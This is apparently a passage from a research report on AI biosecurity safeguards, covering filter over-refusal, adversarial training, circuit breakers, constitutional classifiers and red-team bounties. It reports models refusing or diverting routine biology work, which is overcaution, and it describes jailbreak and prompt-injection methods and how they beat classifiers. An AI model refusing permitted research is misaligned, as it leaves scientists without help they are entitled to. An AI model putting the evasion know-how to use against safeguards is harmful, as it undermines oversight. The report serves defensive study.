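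The system may also answer with a different model. When Anthropic's biology classifier stops a request to Claude Fable 5, the system normally passes it to a less capable Claude model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on those that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, but a test that counts only refusals would miss any loss of quality from the switch.

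### When harmful requests are rare

Even a very accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. These figures are made up. Out of a million requests:

| | Harmful | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | about 5,000 |
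| Allowed | 5 | about 994,900 |

The filter blocks about 50 legitimate requests for each harmful one, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Its J is 0.945, higher than that of any model in RefusalBench's main comparison. J compares the rates at which the filter blocks harmful and legitimate requests but does not account for how common each kind is, so a high J does not mean that most blocks are justified. To block only one legitimate request for each harmful one, the filter would have to block fewer than one in 10,000 legitimate requests.

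The filter is still worth having if letting a harmful request through does more than about 53 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. If a wrongful block wastes an hour of a scientist's time, the 5,000 blocks waste 5,000 hours. A small reduction in the chance of a pandemic could easily justify that. But the benefit depends on how many of the 95 blocked requests would have led to serious harm and whether the people who sent them could get the same help elsewhere, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

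Wrongful blocks also hinder scientists more when a project needs many requests. If an automated process makes 20 requests and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one block is nearly 10%. If each has a 5% chance, it is 64%. In practice, wrongful blocks will probably be concentrated in projects on sensitive subjects, so some scientists will rarely notice the filter while others can hardly work.

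### What over-refusal costs science

Weidener and colleagues are especially concerned about automated processes in which a language model runs a series of specialised programs to design and check a protein. A refusal at any step can stop the whole process. They cite an earlier test of AI agents in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task.

Other scientists have described similar problems. A researcher who answered the Nigerian government's call for a Lassa fever vaccine found that ChatGPT and Claude limited their help, and turned to DeepSeek, which helped design parts of the vaccine. The Register's June 2026 article *It blocked us at 'hello'* covered a report by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, that Fable 5's classifier was switching him to a weaker model at the start of nearly every coding session, even when he typed only "Hello".

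In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe asking several models to summarise research on a way of preparing patient samples for DNA sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, while its predecessor, Opus 5, and four open-weight models did the work. Quick, an expert on the subject, graded the best reports from two of the open-weight models above Opus 5's. This was only one task, but it shows how a developer can lose a user over a refusal that doesn't stop the work. Constantinides and Quick say that Claude's handling of biology had been improving before Opus 5.5.

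These cases come from people with a reason to complain, so they can't show how common the problem is. BioSecBench-Refusal has several authors who work for the biotechnology companies American Wetware and LatchBio, which gives them a commercial interest too. One of them, Patrick Boyle, calls his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering "one of frustration" in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*.

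Their results still raise a serious problem for developers, because over-refusal did not reliably provide protection. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks with a hidden hazard. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, which would make its J negative. The filters seemed to react to words common in ordinary virology or toxicology, while the hazards became clear only when the attached data was analysed. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more of the hidden hazards, so a wider filter does stop some hazardous work, but it also blocks a lot of legitimate research.

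### Why developers accept the cost

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company expected many false alarms but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Its tests had suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user help unavailable elsewhere. Such a user can also make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, so as a safety margin, Anthropic's classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless. The company says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

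As with research fraud, a determined user can switch to a more permissive model. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous questions, but BioTIER recorded only whether a model gave the information requested, not whether it was accurate or complete enough to use. If the most capable model can solve problems that the others can't, blocking its answers still withholds help that users can't get elsewhere. This argument for blocking is much weaker for routine help that many models can give, such as the literature summary that Opus 5.5 refused.

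By August 2026, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. This mainly helped people with medical or educational questions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, says the system still sends life sciences research and development queries to Opus models. By then, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its trusted access programme for life scientists and expected to open enrolment more widely soon. Anthropic reports that the retrained classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement gives no figure for how many it misses, so outsiders can't calculate how the change affected safety.

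Gemini's change between May and July suggests that a model can refuse more hazardous questions without refusing many more benign ones. Its refusal rate for hazardous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of benign questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Some of the over-refusal in other systems may therefore come from imprecise filters, which developers can improve without deciding how much risk to accept. For dual-use work they do have to decide, because an honest scientist and a dangerous one may need the same answer.

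## Training models against attacks

Developers can also make the model itself harder to trick, which could let them rely less on filters that block honest scientists. The main method is adversarial training, in which they attack the model during training and teach it to respond safely to the attacks that worked. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers discovered in 2013 that changes too small to see could make a program mislabel a picture.

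### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training reduces a model's average loss, a number that rises as the model does worse. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst input an attacker can find:

$$\min_\theta \; E_x\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta, x')\Big]$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, x is a harmful request, and A(x) is the set of versions of that request an attacker could send. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives harmful help. The inner part searches for the version with the highest loss, and the outer part changes θ to reduce that loss.

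The book-club chatbot that must not reveal the murderer might have a loss of 0.1 when a reader asks plainly, 0.3 when the reader asks in Welsh and 2.0 when the reader turns the question into a game. The average loss is 0.8, but adversarial training targets the game because it has the highest loss. Once training has cut that loss to 0.2, the Welsh request has the highest loss, so the next round targets that.

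The inner search is fairly easy for images. A pixel's brightness can change by any small amount, so an attacker can use calculus to find which tiny changes raise the loss fastest. The search is harder for text because it is made of separate tokens, with nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". The attacker can use calculus only to identify swaps that might help, and then has to try them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> ways to add 20 tokens to a request.

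It is also unclear which changes belong in A(x). Image researchers usually allow only changes too small to see, so the correct label stays the same. A harmful request can be completely reworded and still ask for the same thing, but changing a single word can also make it harmless. Each attempt is also slow to check, because the model has to write an answer and a person or a program has to judge it.

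A weak search for attacks makes a model look safer than it is. If the developer of the book-club chatbot never tries Welsh, the worst loss they know of after training is 0.2, while the true worst is 0.3. Adversarial training therefore minimises an underestimate of the worst loss, and the size of the error depends on how good the attacker is.

### The training loop

A round of training starts with a set of harmful requests and a rule for what counts as a successful attack. An attacker, which may be a person, an optimisation program or another language model, looks for versions of the requests that get past the current model, and a judge marks which attempts succeeded. The developer then trains the model to respond safely to those attempts, either by showing it good answers or by rewarding it for writing them. The developer also includes ordinary requests in the training, since a model could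 otherwise resist every attack by refusing everything. The attacker then starts again on the updated model.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, at the same time as a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. The project used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs.

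GPT-Red specialised in prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or web page, to divert it from its task. On one set of test scenarios, GPT-Red found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions.

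Yet the same model resisted only 10.3% of OpenAI's severe biology jailbreaks, so its near-perfect resistance to one kind of attack evidently gave it little protection against another.

### Early attempts with language models

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training on a harmless stand-in for catastrophic failure (*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, 2022). They had one model continue short stories and trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which someone got injured. Before adversarial training, the classifier with a strict threshold cut the rate of injuries on ordinary stories from about 2.4% to 0.003%.

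Contractors then wrote stories containing injuries that the classifier failed to detect, and the researchers trained it on these stories. This roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 20 minutes to 44 without a software tool and from 13 to 26 with one. The training did not worsen performance on ordinary stories. Still, a contractor could find a failure in under an hour, even though the classifier almost never failed on ordinary stories.

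Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, and also used adversarial training to strengthen a chat model's own refusals. They trained a small open-weight model against an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose text to add to a request. Running the attack's full search at every training step would have taken too long, so they kept a pool of half-finished attacks and improved some of them at each step.

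The attack they trained against succeeded about 6% of the time, compared with about 30% for Llama 2's chat models. But attacks that used another language model to rewrite the requests in readable prose worked about half the time or more. Later in 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion tailored an attack to this model in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, and it succeeded on all 50 of their test requests.

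### Attacking the model's internal states

Latent adversarial training avoids the difficulty of searching through text by changing the model's internal states directly:

$$\min_\theta \; E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, h(x) + \delta)\Big]$$

Here h(x) is the list of numbers that represents the request partway through the model, δ is the attacker's change to those numbers, and ε limits the size of the change. The numbers can vary smoothly, so the search can use calculus again and takes far fewer steps.

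In 2024, Casper, Schulze and colleagues proposed latent adversarial training, which alters a model's internal activations during training, as a defence against failures that developers have not foreseen. Differently worded attacks may have a similar effect inside a model, such as weakening its refusal signal, so training against that effect could protect against all of them. Later that year, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues chose alterations that push the model towards particular harmful answers. They reported better resistance to jailbreaks than HarmBench's method gave, with a tiny fraction of the computing power.

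Choosing ε is difficult. If it is too small, the training doesn't cover some changes that a real jailbreak could cause, but a value that is too large teaches the model to withstand internal states that no text could produce, which may needlessly reduce its usefulness.

Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024, also work on internal states but need no attacker during training. They disrupt the states that accompany harmful answers, so that a model which starts to give one falls into nonsense. The training loss, as given by Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, is:

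$$\alpha \,\|h_b - h'_b\|^2 + \beta \max\big(0, \cos(h_h, h'_h)\big)$$

The letters b and h mark benign and harmful examples, and the dash marks the model in training rather than the frozen original. The first term keeps the model's states on benign examples where they were. The second penalises states on harmful examples that still point in their original direction. The cosine is 1 if the direction is unchanged and 0 after a turn of 90 degrees, when the penalty disappears. The weights α and β balance the two terms.

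Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers cut the average success rate of a range of attacks from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. They had not trained the models on those attacks, so their result is better evidence of general protection than HarmBench's.

Other researchers soon got past these defences. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made a few simple changes to an existing attack and reached a 100% success rate. Their attack alters the numbers that represent the input, which requires a copy of the model, so users of a hosted chatbot could not use it. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested attacks that needed no such access. They had people attack defended models over whole conversations and succeeded more than 70% of the time, against defences that included circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. Automated attacks that used a single message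 had reportedly succeeded less than 10% of the time against some of these defences.

Attack success rates can also make a defence look weaker than it is. Simko and colleagues note that an automated judge scores one strong text attack highly against circuit breakers, although the resulting answers often begin to stutter and are mostly unusable. Such answers would be little help to someone who needed a working laboratory method.

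They also suggest why circuit breakers have gaps. The loss pushes harmful states away from their old positions without specifying where they should go, so they may end up close to benign ones. Their alternative, a triplet loss, compares two distances:

$$\max\big(0, \; d(h'_h, p) - d(h'_h, h_h) + m\big)$$

Here p is the average of the new harmful states and m is a margin. If m is 0.3 and a harmful state is 0.6 from that average and 0.5 from its old position, the loss is 0.4. The loss falls to zero if training moves the state to 0.2 from the average and 0.9 from its old position. Training therefore pulls harmful states together, and a similar term keeps benign states away from them.

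Simko and colleagues combined this with a form of latent adversarial training. A model's refusals of plain harmful requests show little about how it behaves when an attack works, so they inserted a small attacking network between two of the model's layers to produce harder examples. They reported that attacks on the input's numerical representation succeeded 5% of the time on Llama 3 8B, down from 29% with earlier defences of this kind, and that the success rate of a strong text attack fell from 14% to zero. The results are promising, but they come from the people who designed the defence, and circuit breakers also looked strong in their designers' own tests.

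### A test in biology

*A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (Meng and Zhang, 2025) describes a system meant to protect a small model, Llama 3 8B, against misuse in biology. The system removes risky material from the training data, trains the model on preferences, and filters its inputs and outputs. It also runs an automated attacker and uses the successful attacks to update the training and the filters. Meng and Zhang report that preference training cut the attack success rate from 59.7% to 3.0%.

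They used direct preference optimisation, a relative of RLHF that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The loss for each pair is:

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)} - \ln\frac{\pi_0(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. Suppose the starting model is four times as likely to write a harmful answer as a refusal, and training reverses those odds. The bracket is then ln 16, or about 2.8. With β at 0.1, as in the study, the loss falls only from 0.69 to 0.56, so training still pushes the harmful answer down strongly.

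The 3.0% figure describes the whole system. Meng and Zhang counted an attack as successful only if it got past the input filter, the model and the output filter, so the figure doesn't show how often the trained model alone would have refused. The filters may also have changed between the two measurements. In the red-teaming results, which show the same fall from 59.7% to 3.0%, the share of requests blocked by the input filter rose from 15% to 40%. Training the model cannot explain that rise because the filter acts before the model sees a request, so either the filter or the mix of requests must have changed.

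Meng and Zhang do not state how many attacks they used, but their margins of error allow an estimate. The interval around 59.7% is 55.6% to 63.7%, which implies roughly 560 attacks, and the interval around 3.0% is 1.0% to 5.0%, which implies about 280. The two percentages may therefore come from different sets of attacks.

A smaller test gives cleaner evidence because the input filter blocked 30% of prompts both before and after preference training. On 60 prompts, the training cut the jailbreak success rate from 30% to 10% and raised the share of safe requests that got an acceptable answer from 70% to 90%. If half of the prompts were harmful, as in the researchers' test of their filters, successful attacks fell from nine to three. The training probably helped, but the test is too small to show by how much.

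The filters were fairly crude. The strictest setting caught 73% of harmful prompts but wrongly blocked 43% of safe ones. A middle setting caught 60% and wrongly blocked 7%, which made it much better by Youden's J (0.53 against 0.30).

The study covered only text, and Meng and Zhang left for future work both attacks in other languages and attacks that develop over a conversation. Leaving out conversational attacks is a serious omission, because they defeated the defences that Li and colleagues tested. Meng and Zhang also recommended independent tests on public benchmarks, which they had not run.

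### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, illustrates the effect of adversarial training in a leading commercial model. Before the release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company attributes the improvement to new robustness training techniques but gives few details.

The biology results, which come from separate tests, improved much more. The table gives the share of fixed jailbreaks that each model resisted, including two cheaper models that OpenAI added to the GPT-6 family later that month.

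| Type of jailbreak | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Half of the jailbreaks in each test came from an unfamiliar attacker, so memorising the training attacks can't explain Astra's scores. Even if all of Astra's failures on severe biology were in that half, it would still have resisted 96.4% of the unfamiliar attacks. The same calculation gives at least 83% for cybersecurity.

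OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that could read its answers and change their approach during a conversation. These attackers were quite different from the ones in its training, and Astra again did better than earlier models. All of these tests left out the classifiers and other production safeguards, so they measured the model's own resistance, which the Biosecurity Agent study did not measure.

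Some of the gain came with more refusals of benign requests. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1% of benign biology requests and Astra refused 2.2%. On SecureBio's BioTIER test, a version of Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. Youden's J rose from 0.65 to 0.78, so Astra was better overall at distinguishing benign requests from those it should refuse.

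The cheaper models complicate the picture. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, including legitimate requests.

OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter refusal boundary for users it has flagged. In cybersecurity, the stricter version refuses most of the dual-use help that the standard one allows. In biology, it scored 0.977 on OpenAI's safe completion measure. The switch makes further attempts harder for an attacker OpenAI has flagged, but not for one who has just opened a new account.

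None of these jailbreak tests covers research misconduct. Astra's resistance to attacks involving biology, violence and cybersecurity is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse to help a student hide two awkward results. Other models often comply with that request without any deliberate attack.

### Known attacks and new ones

A developer can test only the attacks it has. If 300 attacks from one source all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of attacks from that source would succeed. This result doesn't apply to attacks from other sources, and a determined attacker will look for those by studying the model for its weakest point.

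In adaptive evaluation, the evaluator studies the defence and builds attacks for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way, including circuit breakers. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

OpenAI's results for prompt injection also suggest that a developer's own tests can be easier than outside ones. In OpenAI's internal test of instructions hidden in other material, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. At that rate, an attacker with 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used attacks selected from its public competitions and estimated an 8.5% chance of success over 15 attempts, well below the 27.0% it estimated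 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests differ in other ways, but a score on one set of attacks does not carry over exactly to another.

OpenAI retested old jailbreaks and found no material loss of protection. It also searched for new ones and found some that got the model to help develop software exploits, then added protections against them. Its red-teamers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, so an outsider would have found the same jailbreaks harder to discover.

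Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. An attack had to obtain forbidden help, and OpenAI also considered how much the attack damaged the model's abilities. Their failure is better evidence than a fixed test because the testers could adapt and could see which safeguard had blocked them, but it covers only what they could do in the time they had.

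Robustness can also disappear when a developer updates a model. Without its classifiers, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help evade DNA screening. SecureBio found this with a test that earlier models had passed, without needing a clever jailbreak. It reported its preliminary findings on 30 October 2026 and received updated versions of the model a week later.

### Making attacks more expensive

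A safeguard may be useful even if it can be broken. Ziegler and colleagues' classifier still failed, but finding a failure took twice as long. OpenAI takes the same view of jailbreaks. One part of its automated search for them used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, or about 23 years on a single chip. The estimate covers only the model under attack, not the models attacking it.

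The extra effort matters more when the developer monitors for attacks. As a hypothetical example, suppose each failed attempt carries a 5% chance that the developer notices and bans the attacker. An attacker would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once before being banned with GPT-5.6 Sol, where 89.7% of the severe biology jailbreaks worked, and about a 27% chance with Astra, where 1.8% worked. If the attacker needed ten separate successes, the chance would be about 94% with Sol and two in a million with Astra.

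The last comparison assumes that every success requires a new search, which is the weakest point in the argument. A universal jailbreak can be reused once someone has found it. An attacker can also search from one account and use the result from another, or copy a published method. In these cases, adversarial training hinders the first discovery much more than later uses. Developers can limit the damage by finding and blocking new jailbreaks quickly, and OpenAI runs a rapid-response programme for this.

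Attacks may also become easier to find as AI improves. GPT-Red found attacks in far more scenarios than people did, and OpenAI keeps it private so that attackers cannot use it. If criminals or hostile governments obtain similar tools, they might complete in a few hours a search that would take a person months. Developers would have better tools too, but would need to find and repair weaknesses before attackers could exploit them.

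For now, making attacks harder and more expensive probably works best against people with little skill, money or patience. It works less well against a well-funded group, although such a group may also have experts and need a chatbot less. The protection Astra's training provides therefore depends on who is attacking it and whether other safeguards catch them before they succeed.

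## Expert tests of biological safeguards

When a jailbreak gets past a model's own refusals, a safety classifier can still block the answer. Developers rely heavily on classifiers in biology, and most public evidence of how well they work comes from experts who have tried to bypass them.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for the company's focus on biology. A virus used in an attack could spread far beyond its first target. Cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits may also have removed some of the practical obstacles to such an attack.

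### Building a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic trains these filters. The researchers first write a constitution, which lists in plain language what the classifier should allow and block. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers then use the constitution to train a separate model that checks the assistant, whereas Constitutional AI used written principles to train the assistant itself.

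A language model with no refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers remove accidental refusals and create more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also use a model to generate new attacks, and they add harmless requests to limit false alarms.

The model writes each example to fit a category, so the example already has a label. This avoids much of the expert labelling that makes RLHF expensive in specialist science, although the quality of the labels depends on the rules and the model that applied them. A developer can also respond to a new danger, or to complaints about over-refusal, by editing the rules and generating new data. Anthropic did this in 2026 to narrow Fable 5's biology classifier, and experts inside and outside the company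 advised on the new rules.

The original system had two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The main part of the output classifier's training loss is:

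$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y \ln p_t + (1-y)\ln(1-p_t)\,\big]$$

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p_t is the estimate after token t, and T is the number of tokens. For a harmful answer, an estimate of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.3, so training pushes the classifier to recognise harmful answers as early as it can. The developer then chooses the threshold, and a lower one stops more attacks but also interrupts more honest chemists.

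### Thousands of hours of attempts

Sharma and colleagues first ran a bug bounty, which pays people who find and report flaws, to test a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to look for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for it. About 183 took an active part. The researchers estimated from usage logs that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

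Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unguarded model, the most successful participant answered six questions by combining several jailbreaks.

The researchers used this result to illustrate why partial success may not be enough for an attacker. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process, the chance of getting one at every step is about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. The true protection is probably smaller, because the calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard and does not account for attackers filling gaps from a textbook.

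The prototype was so strict that it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it useless as a product. Its resistance to attack therefore doesn't show that a filter lenient enough for customers would be as robust.

Sharma and colleagues compared the model's own refusals with the classifiers on a sample of the participants' attacks. A version of Claude without safety training gave substantial harmful detail 16% of the time. Safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% is low probably because participants had reworded the questions so much that even a model without safeguards often gave nothing harmful. The sample came from people trying to beat this particular system, and the model dates from 2024. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that training against attacks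 can now make a model's own refusals much stronger.

The researchers then built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted subjects and rules limited to chemical weapons. They tested it on machine-generated jailbreaks, including types they had left out of its training. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

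In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the method, was later updated to report that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, and then four people got answers to all eight. One of them found a universal jailbreak, and another found one that Anthropic considered borderline.

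These attackers had two advantages that a criminal would lack. They learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness.

### A cheaper successor

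Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that the original design was vulnerable because it screened requests and answers separately. For example, a reader might send the book-club chatbot a numbered list of suspects and ask who did it. A filter that reads only answers would pass the reply "number two", even though it gives away the ending to anyone who has read the question. Attackers had exploited this gap with disguised answers and had also hidden harmful requests inside harmless material.

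The researchers replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This took 50% more compute, so they added a lighter classifier that screens every conversation first and passes suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so a high false-alarm rate there is acceptable.

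In the final version, the lightweight classifier is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal numbers into a score for harmfulness. The probe can detect harm even when the model is helping with a harmful request, because those numbers often still indicate it. It adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the numbers. For one open-weight model, the researchers calculated that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

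A probe that scores an answer as it appears is hard to train because the labels describe whole conversations. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns dangerous. The ordinary loss would push the probe to rate that paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token's loss a weight:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{z_s/\tau}}$$

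Here z is the probe's score at a token, averaged over the 16 most recent tokens, and τ controls how much more weight high-scoring tokens get. With τ at 1, a token that scores 3 gets about 150 times the weight of one that scores −2. The harmless opening therefore hardly counts, and a confident false alarm in a harmless answer is penalised heavily.

The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The combination did better than either part alone, partly because the probe's mistakes overlap less with the larger classifier's than a second separate classifier's would. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

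The next table compares the four designs that paid testers attacked. A serious weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
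| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a twenty-ninth as much compute as the separate classifiers, and Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also describes an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported to 0.05%, but the drop from the more recent version in the table is only about a third.

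The gain in security is less certain. If the final system were no more secure than the separate classifiers, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Bounty participants had also found none in the two-stage system, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

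A successful jailbreak may also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions right, but scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An amateur who can't tell which answers are wrong would get much less help from a model degraded in this way. However, the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

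### From ten minutes to seven hours

Anthropic designed and ran the tests described so far. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also attacks leading models, with their developers' cooperation. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tried. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Well-made jailbreaks evidently don't always degrade a model's answers as much as the ones Cunningham and colleagues measured.

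The UK AI Security Institute found that the time an expert needed to break safeguards against biological misuse rose roughly 40-fold between two leading systems released six months apart. The expert broke the earlier system in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the later one. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

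Seven hours is less than a day's work for one expert, so a delay that long would not stop a well-funded group. The comparison also covers only two systems, not the whole industry. But the testers were more skilled and had better tools by the second test, so the increase may understate how much the safeguards improved.

Safeguards on other subjects were much weaker. Xander Davies, who works on the institute's tests, described one model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. His *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) also reported that breaking recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours, and that open-weight models were even easier to break. Safeguards differ between subjects largely because companies have built special protections for biology, and research misconduct has no comparable protection.

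There is only weak evidence that more capable models resist attacks better. The institute compared models' scores on difficult science questions with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for just under 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). The competition covered many kinds of harmful request, so this figure is not specific to biology. Still, it supports the institute's view that robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into safeguards. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can answer requests in a language or code that the classifier guarding it cannot interpret.

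The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. By then, the Institute's testers had jailbroken every model they had tried.

The institute argues that imperfect safeguards are worth having. If they make the first models with a dangerous ability hard to misuse, governments and scientists have longer to prepare before that ability becomes widely available. Other developers usually reach the same level of ability later and more cheaply, and some of them will protect their models badly.

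### Paying people to find jailbreaks

Outside tests help most when developers fix the flaws that testers find. Davies says the institute found attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, reported them and worked with the company to fix them. It did the same with Anthropic's classifiers.

Bug bounties open this testing to many more people. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to answer ten chemical and biological safety questions with one universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten with several jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered the same top prize for five questions. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Rewards may be rising because universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or because the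 models have become more dangerous.

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), an average of more than 100 people a month had taken part in the company's own jailbreak bounty since May 2025. The bounty paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak that worked on eight biology questions. Participants had to sign confidentiality agreements, so outsiders depend on Anthropic to learn what they found.

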